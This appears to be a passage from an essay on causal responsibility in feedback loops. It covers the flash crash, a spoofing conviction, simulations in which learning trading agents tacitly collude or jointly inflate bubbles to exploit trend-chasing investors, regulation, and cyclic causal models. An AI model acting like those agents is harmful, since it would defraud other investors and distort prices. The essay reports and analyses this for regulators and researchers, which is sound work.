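In 2015 American prosecutors charged a different culprit, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They alleged that his program had placed up to $200 million of sell orders that he never meant to carry out, at times more than a fifth of all the sell orders in the E-mini book. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing. Fake sell orders make it look as if many people want to sell, which tends to push the price down. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

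*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders had made the crash worse but had not triggered it. The two findings are consistent because trading that does no harm on an ordinary day can amplify a fall when someone else is selling heavily.

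A calculation with invented numbers shows how all three explanations could be partly right. Suppose the company's selling alone would lower the price by 1%, and each 1% fall leads other traders to sell enough to lower it by another 0.5%. The total fall is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2%. Now suppose fake orders scare off buyers, so every sale moves the price 1.5 times as far. The company's selling then lowers the price by 1.5%, each 1% fall leads to another 0.75%, and the total fall is 1.5/(1 − 0.75), or 6%.

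| What is removed | Total fall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| The fake orders | 2% |
| The other traders' reactions | 1.5% |
| The company's order | 0% |

Removing the fake orders would have prevented 4 points of the fall, removing the reactions 4.5, and removing the company's order all 6. These amounts add up to 14.5 points, although the price fell by only 6. Someone investigating any one of the three could truthfully report that most of the fall would not have happened without it.

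The real contributions may have been much less equal. Sarao was the only person convicted, but his causal role is the most in doubt. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin used order-book data to argue that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it. By the prosecutors' own timeline, he had switched his program off by 2:40 pm, just before the steepest part of the fall. Neither offence required the prosecutors to prove that he caused a crash.

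### Collusion without an agreement

The programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in simulations that agents that learn their own strategies can end up cooperating against other investors. The agents earned more than competition would allow, although they did not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

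The temptation is clearest with two traders who both know an asset is worth $10 more than its current price. Each unit either one buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | Units bought | Profit | Share of the $10 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 each | $11.11 each | 67% |
| Both hold back | 2.5 each | $12.50 each | 50% |
| One cheats | 3.75 and 2.5 | $14.06 and $9.38 | 62.5% |

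Two trading agents both earn more if both hold back, but each would earn still more by cheating. If they trade repeatedly, the threat of a return to competition can deter cheating. Cheating gains an agent $1.56 once, and each round of competition afterwards costs it $1.39, so the threat of two such rounds is enough if future profits count almost as much as present ones. When both agents hold back, the price moves only halfway to the asset's true value, so other investors lose because they can learn less about that value from the price.

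Dou and colleagues used a richer market based on Kyle's model, with several informed speculators, "noise" traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news about the asset's value, and a dealer who set the price. The speculators used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The only past information they had was the previous round's price and asset value.

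Where random trading was light and many investors ignored the news, the speculators learned to punish apparent cheating with what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They normally traded with restraint, but a large price deviation set off a round of aggressive trading that lowered profits for all of them. The strategy requires fairly light random trading, because traders can't tell whether a rival has cheated when random orders move the price a lot. Dou and colleagues proved that even perfectly rational traders cannot sustain this kind of collusion when random trading is heavy enough.

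The speculators still made excess profits in noisy markets, but because a flaw in how they learned made them abandon aggressive strategies after bad luck. Suppose a cautious strategy always earns 10, while an aggressive one earns either 30 or −6 with equal chances, an average of 12. A learner that correctly values the aggressive strategy at 12, but gives half the weight in its estimate to the latest result, lowers that estimate to 3 after one bad round. It then switches to the cautious strategy and stops collecting the results that would correct the mistake. A lucky round raises the estimate only temporarily, because the learner keeps using the aggressive strategy until one or more bad results drive it away. If the learner gave the latest result only a tenth of the weight, one bad round would lower the estimate to 10.2, and it would keep using the aggressive strategy.

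When every speculator makes this error, they all trade cautiously and profit. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The difference matters to a regulator because a quieter market strengthens the first and weakens the second. In both cases, prices became less informative and liquidity fell, meaning it became harder to trade without moving the price. Hall reports that profits in some of the simulated markets came close to those of a full cartel.

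The paper presents these simulations as a proof of concept, and they can't show how common such behaviour is on real exchanges. All the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helped them to collude but wasn't strictly necessary. Dou and colleagues think real firms might converge in this way, either because they build on similar models or because an upgrade by one would lead the others to upgrade too, until nobody made much profit. The second reason is doubtful because the first firm to upgrade would gain for a while, the same temptation that breaks up cartels. Hall recalls that in very fast trading, the race for better technology drove human traders out altogether.

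### Planning a bubble together

In later simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, the agents plan ahead as well as react. Itay Goldstein's slides on the European Central Bank's website describe agents that learn to create a price bubble by buying aggressively at the same time, then sell together and cause a crash-like reversal. The agents target positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

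The scheme works even if nothing is known about the asset. Suppose it is worth $100, each unit bought or sold moves the price by $1, and trend-chasers trade half a unit for each $1 change they see. The steps are:

1. An agent buys 10 units, paying $105 on average and raising the price to $110.
2. The trend-chasers see a $10 rise and buy 5 units, raising the price to $115.
3. The agent sells its 10 units for $110 on average, and the price falls to $105.
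4. The trend-chasers see a $10 fall and sell their 5 units, returning the price to $100.

The agent makes $50 and the trend-chasers lose $50. If two agents each buy 10 units at once, the price rises twice as far, the trend-chasers buy twice as much, and each agent makes $100. Each agent therefore has a reason to act with the other, and they don't need to exchange messages because each can infer the other's actions from the price. In this example, the agents profit only because their own purchases change what other people want to buy, just as the two-week recommender profited from the appetite it had created.

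Goldstein's slides add that early theoretical work suggests human traders may still have the advantage over AI agents in many cases.

### Many agents and one signal

Agents can also cause problems without acting strategically towards one another. If 100 agents each buy or sell one unit and decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling is 10 units. A modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair of agents raises the imbalance to about 46 units, and it reaches 100 if they all do the same thing. An auditor who examined any one agent could not tell the three cases apart. This is why the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* treats firms' collective behaviour as a possible source of instability even when each firm manages its own risks well.

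The Bank is now using simulations to study the problem. Its Project Logos, a joint effort with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, puts agents built on language models into an artificial market. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, says the project aims to find out which features of an agent's design could produce herding. In a letter to Parliament reported in Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

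Breeden's speech is milder than the headlines about a "market meltdown". Breeden warns only that agents reacting alike could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. Later in the speech, she mentions a meltdown as something that might justify a market-wide limit or halt on trading if faulty AI models caused it.

Most trading firms are not yet close to handing over control to AI. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence of advanced AI in core trading and investment. A main reason was that firms judged such systems too hard to interpret and predict to be worth the risk. Two years earlier, Hall had described a common compromise in which firms use deep learning to look for trading signals, then trade on them with simpler programs. Breeden also says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk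 work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the financial firms that completed the full survey, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they probably reflect customer service and office work more than trading. In November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, nevertheless cites recent incidents as further evidence that both single agents and groups of interacting agents are hard to control.

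### Whose intent?

American law makes it hard to punish a learned strategy, because most of its rules on market manipulation depend on the trader's state of mind. A spoofing charge requires that the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. Cancelling alone doesn't prove this intent, since honest traders often cancel orders too. In Sarao's case, prosecutors had messages in which he asked a programmer for software that would cancel his orders when the market came close to them. If an agent learns the same tactic in training, there may be no such message. Its developer may have asked only for profit, and the firm's managers may never have noticed the pattern.

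Collusion raises a similar problem because the main American law against it, the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, and the simulated speculators never made one. Some manipulation offences require only recklessness, which would make it easier to hold a firm liable if it ignored warning signs, but not if there were none.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's behavioural test is whether training would have produced the same conduct if the system had no influence. This gives clearer answers than a search for intent. Agents would not learn to create bubbles if trend-chasers ignored the price, and the price-trigger speculators would have no reason to hold back if their rivals never reacted, so both exploit their influence. The speculators in noisy markets would stay cautious anyway, because they learned caution from bad luck. Under the test, they do not exploit their influence, even though their caution harms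 other investors.

Another approach is to judge trading by its effect. Under the market abuse rules of the UK and the EU, an order that gives a false or misleading signal about a price can count as manipulation whatever the trader intended, although a trader with a legitimate reason may have a defence. Criminal charges in the UK still generally depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Judging the effect suits the bubble, where there are purchases to point to, much better than it suits excessive caution. In the two-trader example, each colluding trader buys 2.5 units instead of 3.33, and no rule obliges anyone to buy more. An effect is also hard to assign to one firm when, as in the flash crash, the fall would have been much smaller if any one of several parties had been absent.

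Hall would hold the manager who deploys the agent responsible. Under this proposal, a firm that chooses a complex model over a simpler one must answer for any harm that comes from the difference, and can't use the model's unexpected behavior as an excuse. Hall wants firms to test agents in artificial markets alongside other learning agents, train them on the regulator's rule book, and fit them with loss limits and a kill switch. Hall also wants tests to detect agents that have learned to profit from instability or have learned only to avoid getting caught.

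Duties of this kind don't require anyone to show that the agent intended anything, and they apply before any harm occurs. Their weakness is that a firm can test its own agent but usually can't test it against its rivals' agents. Firms may also have little reason to look for harm that falls on everyone else, a concern the Bank of England raised in March. By June, Breeden was saying that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers describes this in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* as a possible change of course, after years in which the Bank had insisted that its existing rules were enough.

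An exchange can halt trading without first establishing who is responsible. In the flash crash, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45 pm, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Individual shares, which trade elsewhere, kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. This is an argument for the market-wide halt that Breeden has raised. But halts respond to sudden price movements, so they don't address agents that quietly hold back from competing without causing such movements.

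## Causal models that allow cycles

In the flash-crash example, the company's selling lowered the price by 1% and each 1% fall led to another 0.5%, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or 2%. A quicker way to get this total, *f*, is to solve *f* = 1 + 0.5*f*, which gives *f* = 2. The sum follows the fall step by step, and nothing in it causes itself, but the equation skips the steps and has *f* on both sides.

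The two methods correspond to two ways of writing a feedback loop as a causal model. An *unrolled model* gives each variable a separate copy for each time step, so its arrows never form a cycle. An *equilibrium model* has one copy of each variable and allows cycles, but describes only the values at which the loop settles.

### One loop, modelled twice

In the unrolled version of the recommender model, arrows run from week 1's appetite to week 1's hours shown, from both of these to week 2's appetite, and so on. The three-week table in the first section was an unrolled model worked through by hand. To get the equilibrium model, we require next week's appetite to equal this week's:

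- *p* = 1 + 0.5*p* + 0.4*a*
- *a* = *g* · *p*

The first equation simplifies to *p* = 2 + 0.8*a*, and combining it with the second gives *p* = 1/(0.5 − 0.4*g*). The appetite settles at 2 hours when *g* = 0, at 3.33 hours when *g* = 0.5 and at 10 hours when *g* = 1. The appetite of the user in the earlier table had risen from 2 hours to 4.17, only about a quarter of the way to 10.

As in the gas grill example, an intervention replaces one equation. If a regulator orders the recommender to show 4 hours every week, *a* = 4 replaces the second equation and the appetite settles at 5.2 hours. If something holds the appetite at 4 hours instead, *p* = 4 replaces the first equation, and a recommender with *g* = 1 shows 4 hours. Each variable affects the other, and the arithmetic is no harder than in an acyclic model.

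However, the equilibrium model leaves out time. Suppose the recommender shows 4 hours in week 1 only, then goes back to matching the user's appetite. In the unrolled model, the appetite in week 2 is 3.6 hours instead of 2.8. The difference then shrinks by a tenth each week, and the appetite approaches 10 hours either way. The equilibrium model can't represent this because its interventions last forever.

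Timing can also reverse a comparison. The table shows the user's appetite under two recommenders, one that matches the user's appetite and one that always shows 4 hours.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches appetite (*g* = 1) | 2 | 2.8 | 3.52 | 4.17 | 4.75 | 5.28 | 10 |
| Always shows 4 hours | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

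Suppose the user complains that the matching recommender has left them with a bigger appetite than a steady 4 hours would have. The complaint is false in week 5 but true in week 6. The equilibrium model gives only the last column.

### No solution, one or many

In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2021), Bongers, Forré and colleagues worked out which properties of acyclic models still hold when the graph contains cycles. They note that the processes behind cyclic models are acyclic over time. Cycles appear when a modeller approximates such a process or describes only its equilibrium.

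A cyclic model can have several solutions or none, as with the gas grill with a device that read the meat. The recommender model can have either problem when *g* = 1.25. Habit and the recommender together then carry over all of this week's appetite (0.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1), and other sources add an hour of new appetite, so the equilibrium equation is *p* = 1 + *p*, which has no solution. Without that hour, the equation would be *p* = *p*, which every number satisfies.

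The unrolled model explains both cases. In the first, the appetite rises by an hour every week and never settles. In the second, it stays at its starting value, which the equilibrium model doesn't include.

A set of variables is *uniquely solvable* if its equations have exactly one solution, whatever values the outside factors and the other variables take. (The formal definition ignores values of the outside factors that have zero probability.) Bongers and colleagues call a model *simple* if every set of its variables is uniquely solvable. The definition covers every set because an intervention fixes some variables and leaves the equations for the rest to be solved. In a simple model, each intervention and each counterfactual therefore has one well-defined result. A modeller can leave out unobserved variables without changing the predicted effects of interventions on the others, and the arrows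 keep their ordinary causal meaning. All acyclic models are simple, and so is the recommender model at any *g* except 1.25.

A model with one solution may lose it after an intervention. Suppose *g* is 1.25 but the user is trying to cut down, and the effort reduces next week's appetite by a fifth of this week's. The equilibrium equation becomes *p* = 1 + *p* − 0.2*p*, so the appetite settles at 5 hours. The but-for test sets the user's effort to zero, which brings back *p* = 1 + *p*. That equation has no solution, so there is no settled appetite to compare with the 5 hours, although the unrolled model still gives an answer for any particular week. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) contains an example with the same structure, in which fixing one of the three variables removes the solution and fixing a second one as well brings a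 solution back.

### Where a loop would settle, and whether it does

When *g* = 1.5 the recommender model is simple again, and its only solution is an appetite of −10 hours. The actual appetite starts at 2 hours, 12 hours away from this solution, and the distance grows by a tenth every week, so the loop never reaches −10. By week 30 the user's appetite for sensational video exceeds the number of hours in a week, though some other limit, such as the need for sleep, would have stopped the growth long before then.

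*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) separates the question of where a loop would settle, which existing theory on cyclic models covers, from the question of whether it settles there. The recommender model shows that these questions differ. Each week, the distance between the appetite and its equilibrium is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.4*g*. The equilibrium equation has exactly one solution unless this multiplier is exactly 1, but the loop settles only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1.

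| *g* | Weekly multiple | Solution | What the appetite does, starting at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Stays at 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.33 | Rises towards 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | Rises towards 10 |
| 1.25 | 1 | None | Rises by an hour a week |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | −10 | Rises faster every week |

A negative number of hours is obviously wrong, but the equilibrium often looks plausible even when the system doesn't settle there. Desai and colleagues describe a digital thermostat that corrects too strongly. Suppose the target is 20 degrees, and whenever the room is a degree too warm, the correction leaves it a degree too cold at the next reading. The multiple is then −1, and the room alternates between 19 and 21 forever. With a weaker correction it would settle at 20, and with a stronger one the swings would grow. The equilibrium is 20 degrees in all three cases. In the alternating case the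 long-run average is also 20, so an analyst who checked only averages would think the equilibrium model was working.

An auditor could get a better warning that a loop is nearing the point where it stops settling by watching the size of the swings that random disturbances cause. Suppose chance events typically push the user's appetite up or down by an hour each week. The appetite then typically varies around its equilibrium by 1.4 hours when *g* = 0.5, 2.3 hours when *g* = 1 and 5 hours when *g* = 1.2.

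The shortcut from the flash-crash example requires this check too. If each 1% fall had led other traders to sell enough to cause another 1.2% fall, the equation would be *f* = 1 + 1.2*f*, whose solution is −5. Taken literally, that solution means the company's selling would have raised the price by 5%. In the step-by-step version, the price keeps falling until something outside the equations stops it, such as a trading halt.

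Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, find the same gap in models of people or firms who respond to one another's choices. They still treat an equilibrium as valid even if repeated adjustment would lead away from it, and they calculate the effect of an intervention by changing the model and solving it again. That may be reasonable for firms that can work out the equilibrium and go straight to it, but it would be a strange way to model a viewer, whose appetite changes a little at a time in response to what they have just watched.

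### Intervening before or after the loop settles

Even if a loop settles, its equilibrium model can wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) showed that intervening on the process and then letting it settle can give a different result from letting it settle and then intervening on the equilibrium equations.

They agree in the recommender model as it stands. If the recommender shows 4 hours every week, the appetite settles at 5.2 hours by either route. But suppose the company instead gives its recommender a target, an appetite of 6 hours. Each week the recommender adds half an hour of video for every hour by which the appetite falls short, and removes half an hour for every hour by which it exceeds the target:

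next week's *a* = *a* + 0.5 × (6 − *p*)

Once the loop has settled, next week's *a* equals this week's, so the two cancel, leaving *p* = 6. The user's equation, *p* = 2 + 0.8*a*, then gives *a* = 5.

Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon used a method called causal ordering to infer causes from equilibrium equations like these. The analyst first solves the equations that can be solved on their own, then finds which variables the remaining equations determine. Here *p* = 6 can be solved on its own, so the target determines the appetite. The user's equation then determines the hours shown. The resulting graph runs from the target to the appetite to the hours shown, with no arrow from the hours shown back to the appetite.

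Now a regulator limits the recommender to 2.5 hours a week. In the equilibrium graph, the limit replaces the equation for the hours shown and leaves the appetite at 6 hours. But in the weekly process, the appetite falls to 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 hours. A company that relied on the graph would wrongly conclude that the limit could not help the user.

The company's records could seem to support the same mistake. Suppose a second user gets 2 hours of new appetite a week from other sources, while the first gets 1. The second user needs only 2.5 hours of video to reach the target, and the first needs 5. Both end up with an appetite of 6 hours, so appetite looks unrelated to the hours shown. Desai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. When a controller keeps adjusting until it hits its target, the settled value of what it controls carries no information about the system being controlled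 or the disturbances acting on it.

One way to avoid the error is to keep the recommender's equation attached to the hours shown, even though those hours cancel out of the equation. The regulator's limit then replaces the right equation, and the model correctly gives 4 hours. But this model isn't simple, because its equations have no solution if something holds the appetite at 7 hours. In that case, the recommender cuts the hours shown by half an hour every week.

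Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disputes Dash's conclusion that such failures count against equilibrium models. For some systems, fixing a variable and letting it vary freely lead to two incompatible causal models, and Weinberger argues that there is no basis for preferring either. The graph above correctly predicts that if the company raises its target to 7 hours, the appetite rises to 7 and the hours shown rise to 6.25. It is therefore defensible as a way to predict the effect of new targets. In a dispute over responsibility, however, people usually want to know what would have happened if the recommender had shown something else, and the other model is plainly better for answering that question.

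### What would have happened to one user

The calculations so far were for a user whose numbers are all known. A counterfactual about a real person also has to use what actually happened to that person. The usual method is a *twin model*, which has one copy of the equations for what happened and another for the alternative, with the same outside factors in both.

Suppose a user's appetite has settled at 12 hours under a recommender with *g* = 1, while the standard user's would have settled at 10. If the difference comes from this user's other sources of new appetite, these must supply 1.2 hours a week instead of 1. Putting 1.2 into the second copy with *g* = 0.5 gives 1.2/0.3 = 4, so this user's appetite would have settled at 4 hours if the recommender had responded half as strongly.

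The counterfactual answer depends on where the difference comes from. If this user had the usual hour from other sources but were slightly more easily influenced (about 0.417 rather than 0.4), the appetite would also have settled at 12 hours, but the answer would be 3.4. Someone who knows only that the appetite settled at 12 hours can't tell these two users apart.

When *g* is halved, the recommender still responds to the user, so the hours shown aren't fixed at a particular value. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) studies changes of this kind. A shift–scale intervention multiplies the right-hand side of one variable's equation by a number and adds another. Multiplying by zero gives an ordinary intervention. An order to show a fifth less than the system otherwise would is a shift–scale intervention, and is probably closer to what a regulator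 would ask for than a fixed number of hours.

Saha and colleagues proved that these counterfactuals have a single answer if the equations form a *contraction*, meaning that putting any two sets of values through them shrinks the distance between the sets to at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of what it was. A contraction has exactly one solution, for the same reason that retraining leads to a single stable model when people react weakly enough. Multiplying a response by a number between −1 and 1 preserves the contraction because it only weakens the response. A larger multiplier is guaranteed to preserve it only if the multiplier's size times that fraction is still below 1.

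At *g* = 0.5, the recommender model is a contraction with a factor of 0.9, so any reduction in *g* is safe. The guarantee does not cover increases that take the product above 1. It is cautious, because doubling *g* takes the product to 1.8 and the loop still settles, at 10 hours. But larger increases can fail, since multiplying *g* by 2.5 leaves no solution, and multiplying it by 3 gives a solution of −10, which the appetite never reaches.

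The researchers' example is an economy in which spending raises income and income raises spending. A reform reduces the effect of spending and of random shocks on income by a fifth, and pays every household one unit of income. Average income rises by 82% and average spending by 29%. The formulas also work for individual households. With the reform, a household that had earned 2 units and spent 2 would have earned about 2.71 and spent about 2.36.

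As Saha and colleagues acknowledge, many real feedback systems have a single equilibrium without being contractions everywhere. The recommender model at *g* = 1 is an example, because an extra hour of appetite brings a full extra hour of video. The contraction condition is also hard to check for a system that can only be observed from outside, and most people who would want to bring a complaint against a system have only that outside view.

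### Taking the effects of interventions as given

All of these difficulties come from solving equations. Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023) avoid solving them in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* by defining a *causal space*, which starts from a list of interventions and their effects. For every set of variables and every combination of values they could be set to, the list gives the resulting probabilities for the whole system. The list must follow only two rules: intervening on nothing changes nothing, and a variable that someone sets to a value has that value.

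Their example of a cycle is the rice market in South Korea. If the government buys or releases rice to keep the supply at 3 million tonnes, the price averages 4,500 won per kilogram. If it fixes the price at 6,000 won, farmers grow more and the supply averages 4 million tonnes. Supply and price affect each other, and finding either effect doesn't require solving an equation. For the recommender, the list would record an appetite of 5.2 when the hours shown are fixed at 4, and 4 hours shown when the appetite is fixed at 4.

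The obvious drawback is that someone has to supply the list. The two equations of the recommender model are enough to calculate the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried. In a causal space, that effect has to be known already or come from further assumptions. Park and colleagues don't propose to replace existing methods. They concede that causal spaces are harder to interpret, and they expect other models to be more useful in most situations that suit those models. They also leave counterfactuals and actual causes largely to future work, so causal spaces can't yet be used to determine whether a recommender harmed a particular user.

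*Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) uses graphs in which variables that settle together form a block, joined by lines without arrowheads. Arrows run only between blocks and never form a cycle. This is a natural way to draw a market that responds as a whole to a change in interest rates. It suits a dispute between a user and a recommender less well, because both would be in the same block, and a line without an arrowhead doesn't distinguish the user's influence on the recommender from the recommender's influence on the user.

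### The price of unrolling

Causal models can handle feedback loops, but if a model leaves out time, its equations may not have exactly one solution. Unrolling the loop over time guarantees a single solution again, so definitions written for acyclic models apply. The unrolled model is also the more natural choice for a dispute about what a system did to one person over several months, because the dispute is about a particular stretch of time.

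The modeller must choose a time step. In a conversation with a chatbot, each message is an obvious step. The choice is harder for a video site, because a viewer may react to one clip before choosing the next. If the records are monthly, the viewer and the recommender influence each other many times within a single step, so the cycle reappears inside it. Park and colleagues point out that in a continuous process there is always another moment between any two, so no earlier value is the direct cause of a later one. Markets are nearly continuous, although an exchange's record of each order puts events in sequence.

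Unrolling also takes a lot of data. Modelling two years in weekly steps requires 104 copies of each variable, and the modeller must know or assume how each copy depends on those before it. An equilibrium model needs only the settled values, but a loop can take a long time to settle. The appetite takes 8 weeks to come within a tenth of an hour of its equilibrium when *g* = 0.5, and 42 weeks when *g* = 1. If the company adjusts its recommender every month, the user's appetite may never be near the equilibrium of any version.

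How slowly the surroundings must change depends on what the modeller wants to predict. Desai and colleagues give the example of a supervising controller for a convoy of vehicles. A model that treated the vehicles' own control loops as already settled predicted the controller's speed of response to within 1% when the controller was about 5 times slower than the loops. Predicting the size of the controller's random variation to within 10% required it to be about 76 times slower.

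Even complete records may not be enough to estimate the numbers in the equations. With *g* = 1, the hours shown always equal the appetite, so next week's appetite is 0.9 hours higher for each extra hour shown. Only 0.4 of that is the recommender's effect, and the other 0.5 comes from the user's habit. An analyst who had only these records would attribute to the recommender more than twice its real effect. Estimates can also be too low. In one of Desai and colleagues' simulated loops, the standard statistical method estimated an effect of −0.125 when the true effect was +1. As with predictions, randomising solves the problem. When the researchers added random changes from outside the loop and used only the resulting variation, the estimate was 0.99.

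## Finding the cause of one event in a loop

An investigator who has an unrolled model of the recommender and the user, and knows every number in it, can calculate what would have happened after any change. It may still be unclear which events to call the causes of what did happen. This problem arises even in cases much simpler than a loop.

### When the but-for test fails

Halpern illustrates the main weakness of the but-for test with an example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Under the but-for test, neither throw was a cause.

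The test also fails when two causes act together and each is enough to produce the outcome. In an example from *Causes and Explanations*, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest. If either match alone would burn the forest, neither is a but-for cause, because the forest would have burned without it. Each match is a but-for cause only if the fire needs both.

The Halpern–Pearl definition keeps the but-for idea but lets the investigator hold some of the other facts fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

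1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. If we switch X to some alternative, and hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, the outcome doesn't happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, the model needs variables for who throws and for whose rock hits. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. No matter what we hold fixed, taking away Billy's throw makes no difference, because Suzy's rock still hits. The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

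A cause can have several parts. In the forest where one match is enough, removing one lit match doesn't prevent the fire, but removing both does, so the pair is the cause and each match is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition let the investigator give the other variables values they never had, such as the second match being unlit, so each match was a cause by itself. Those versions needed a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Halpern prefers to keep the other variables at their actual values, but admits he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

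### What goes wrong in a cyclic model

The second condition depends on what happens after a change, and only an acyclic model is sure to have exactly one solution. In Halpern and Pearl's untested version for cyclic models, the condition is met if the outcome is missing from at least one solution. This version can fail when a change leaves no solution.

In the previous section, one user's effort to cut down kept their appetite at 5 hours. If the only alternative was not to try, the equilibrium equation for that alternative has no solution, and therefore no solution in which the appetite is high. The effort then doesn't count as a cause of the appetite staying low, even though the appetite would have kept rising without it.

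Unrolling the loop avoids this problem. With *g* = 1, the user's appetite rose from 2 hours to 4.17 hours by week 4. Suppose the user complains that their appetite was above 3 hours in week 4. The table shows what happens if we remove one week's video and let the recommender respond normally in the other weeks.

| Weeks with no sensational video | Appetite in week 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.17 |
| Week 1 | 3.52 |
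| Week 2 | 3.16 |
| Week 3 | 2.76 |
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 2.8 |

The video shown in week 3 was a cause by itself, while the videos shown in weeks 1 and 2 were a cause only together. Holding other facts fixed doesn't show that either of those two was a cause by itself, because the actual values were all higher than they would otherwise have been, and holding them there only keeps the appetite up. The answer also depends on the exact complaint. If the user had complained of an appetite above 4 hours, each week's video would have been a cause by itself.

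### Many causes that each seem dispensable

The problem grows when the records are more detailed. Suppose the 2 hours shown in week 1 consisted of eight 15-minute videos, each of which added 6 minutes to the next week's appetite. That appetite was 2.8 hours, and the user complains that it was at least 2.5. Removing one video lowers the appetite to 2.7 hours, and removing four lowers it below 2.5. Any four videos together were therefore a cause, though no single video was, and there are 70 ways to choose four from eight. An investigator with only weekly records would find a single cause, the 2 hours of video. With records for each minute, a cause would consist of any 46 of the 120 minutes.

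Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, object to definitions whose answers depend on how the model is written. In their example, three dials can each point to −1, 0 or 1. One lamp lights if at least two dials match, and a second lights if at least one of the three numbers is missing from the dials, so the lamps are always on or off together. Yet when the dials point to 1, −1 and −1, Halpern's definition makes the dial at 1 a cause of the second lamp being lit but not of the first. The equations for the second lamp include a separate variable for whether each number is missing, and holding one of those variables fixed changes the answer.

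Halpern and Pearl consider it an advantage that causes depend on the model, because people can then argue about which model better represents the situation, as they already do in court. That is a good reply when two models differ on the facts, but it is less convincing for the eight videos, where the weekly and the detailed records are both accurate. A company could make every recommendation look unnecessary by keeping more detailed records.

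Using ever shorter time steps doesn't solve this. Peters and Halpern (2021) note in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* that a modeller who uses time steps has to check that the length of the steps doesn't affect the results. Their models can have a variable for every instant, but then there may be no smallest cause. In one example, a room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. It cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time and reaches 18 degrees at time 20, when the thermostat has to switch the heater on.

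The heater being off seems an obvious cause of the room reaching 18 degrees, yet no period of it being off before time 20 meets the third condition. Every such period meets the second condition, because the room would have been warmer at time 20 if the heater had been on during it. But every period also contains a shorter one that would have made a difference, such as its first half, or the first half of that half, so none meets the third.

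This example avoids the problem because switching the heater on at a single instant can leave it running for a while. The heater being off at that instant therefore counts as a cause, and an instant has no smaller parts. Peters and Halpern don't expect this to work for every system, and they say that finding a definition that does is an open problem. The difficulty comes partly from asking about exactly 18 degrees. If the question is why the room cooled to about 19, a very short period with the heater off isn't enough to matter.

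### A pattern of behaviour as the cause

One possible solution that Peters and Halpern mention, but don't develop, is to let the cause be the fact that the heater was off during *some* period. *Temporal causality* is a theory with a similar idea at its centre, in which causes and effects are patterns over time. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, give three conditions for a pattern to be the cause of an effect:

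- What actually happened fits both the pattern and the effect.
- In the most similar alternatives that don't fit the pattern, the effect doesn't occur.
- No narrower pattern meets these conditions.

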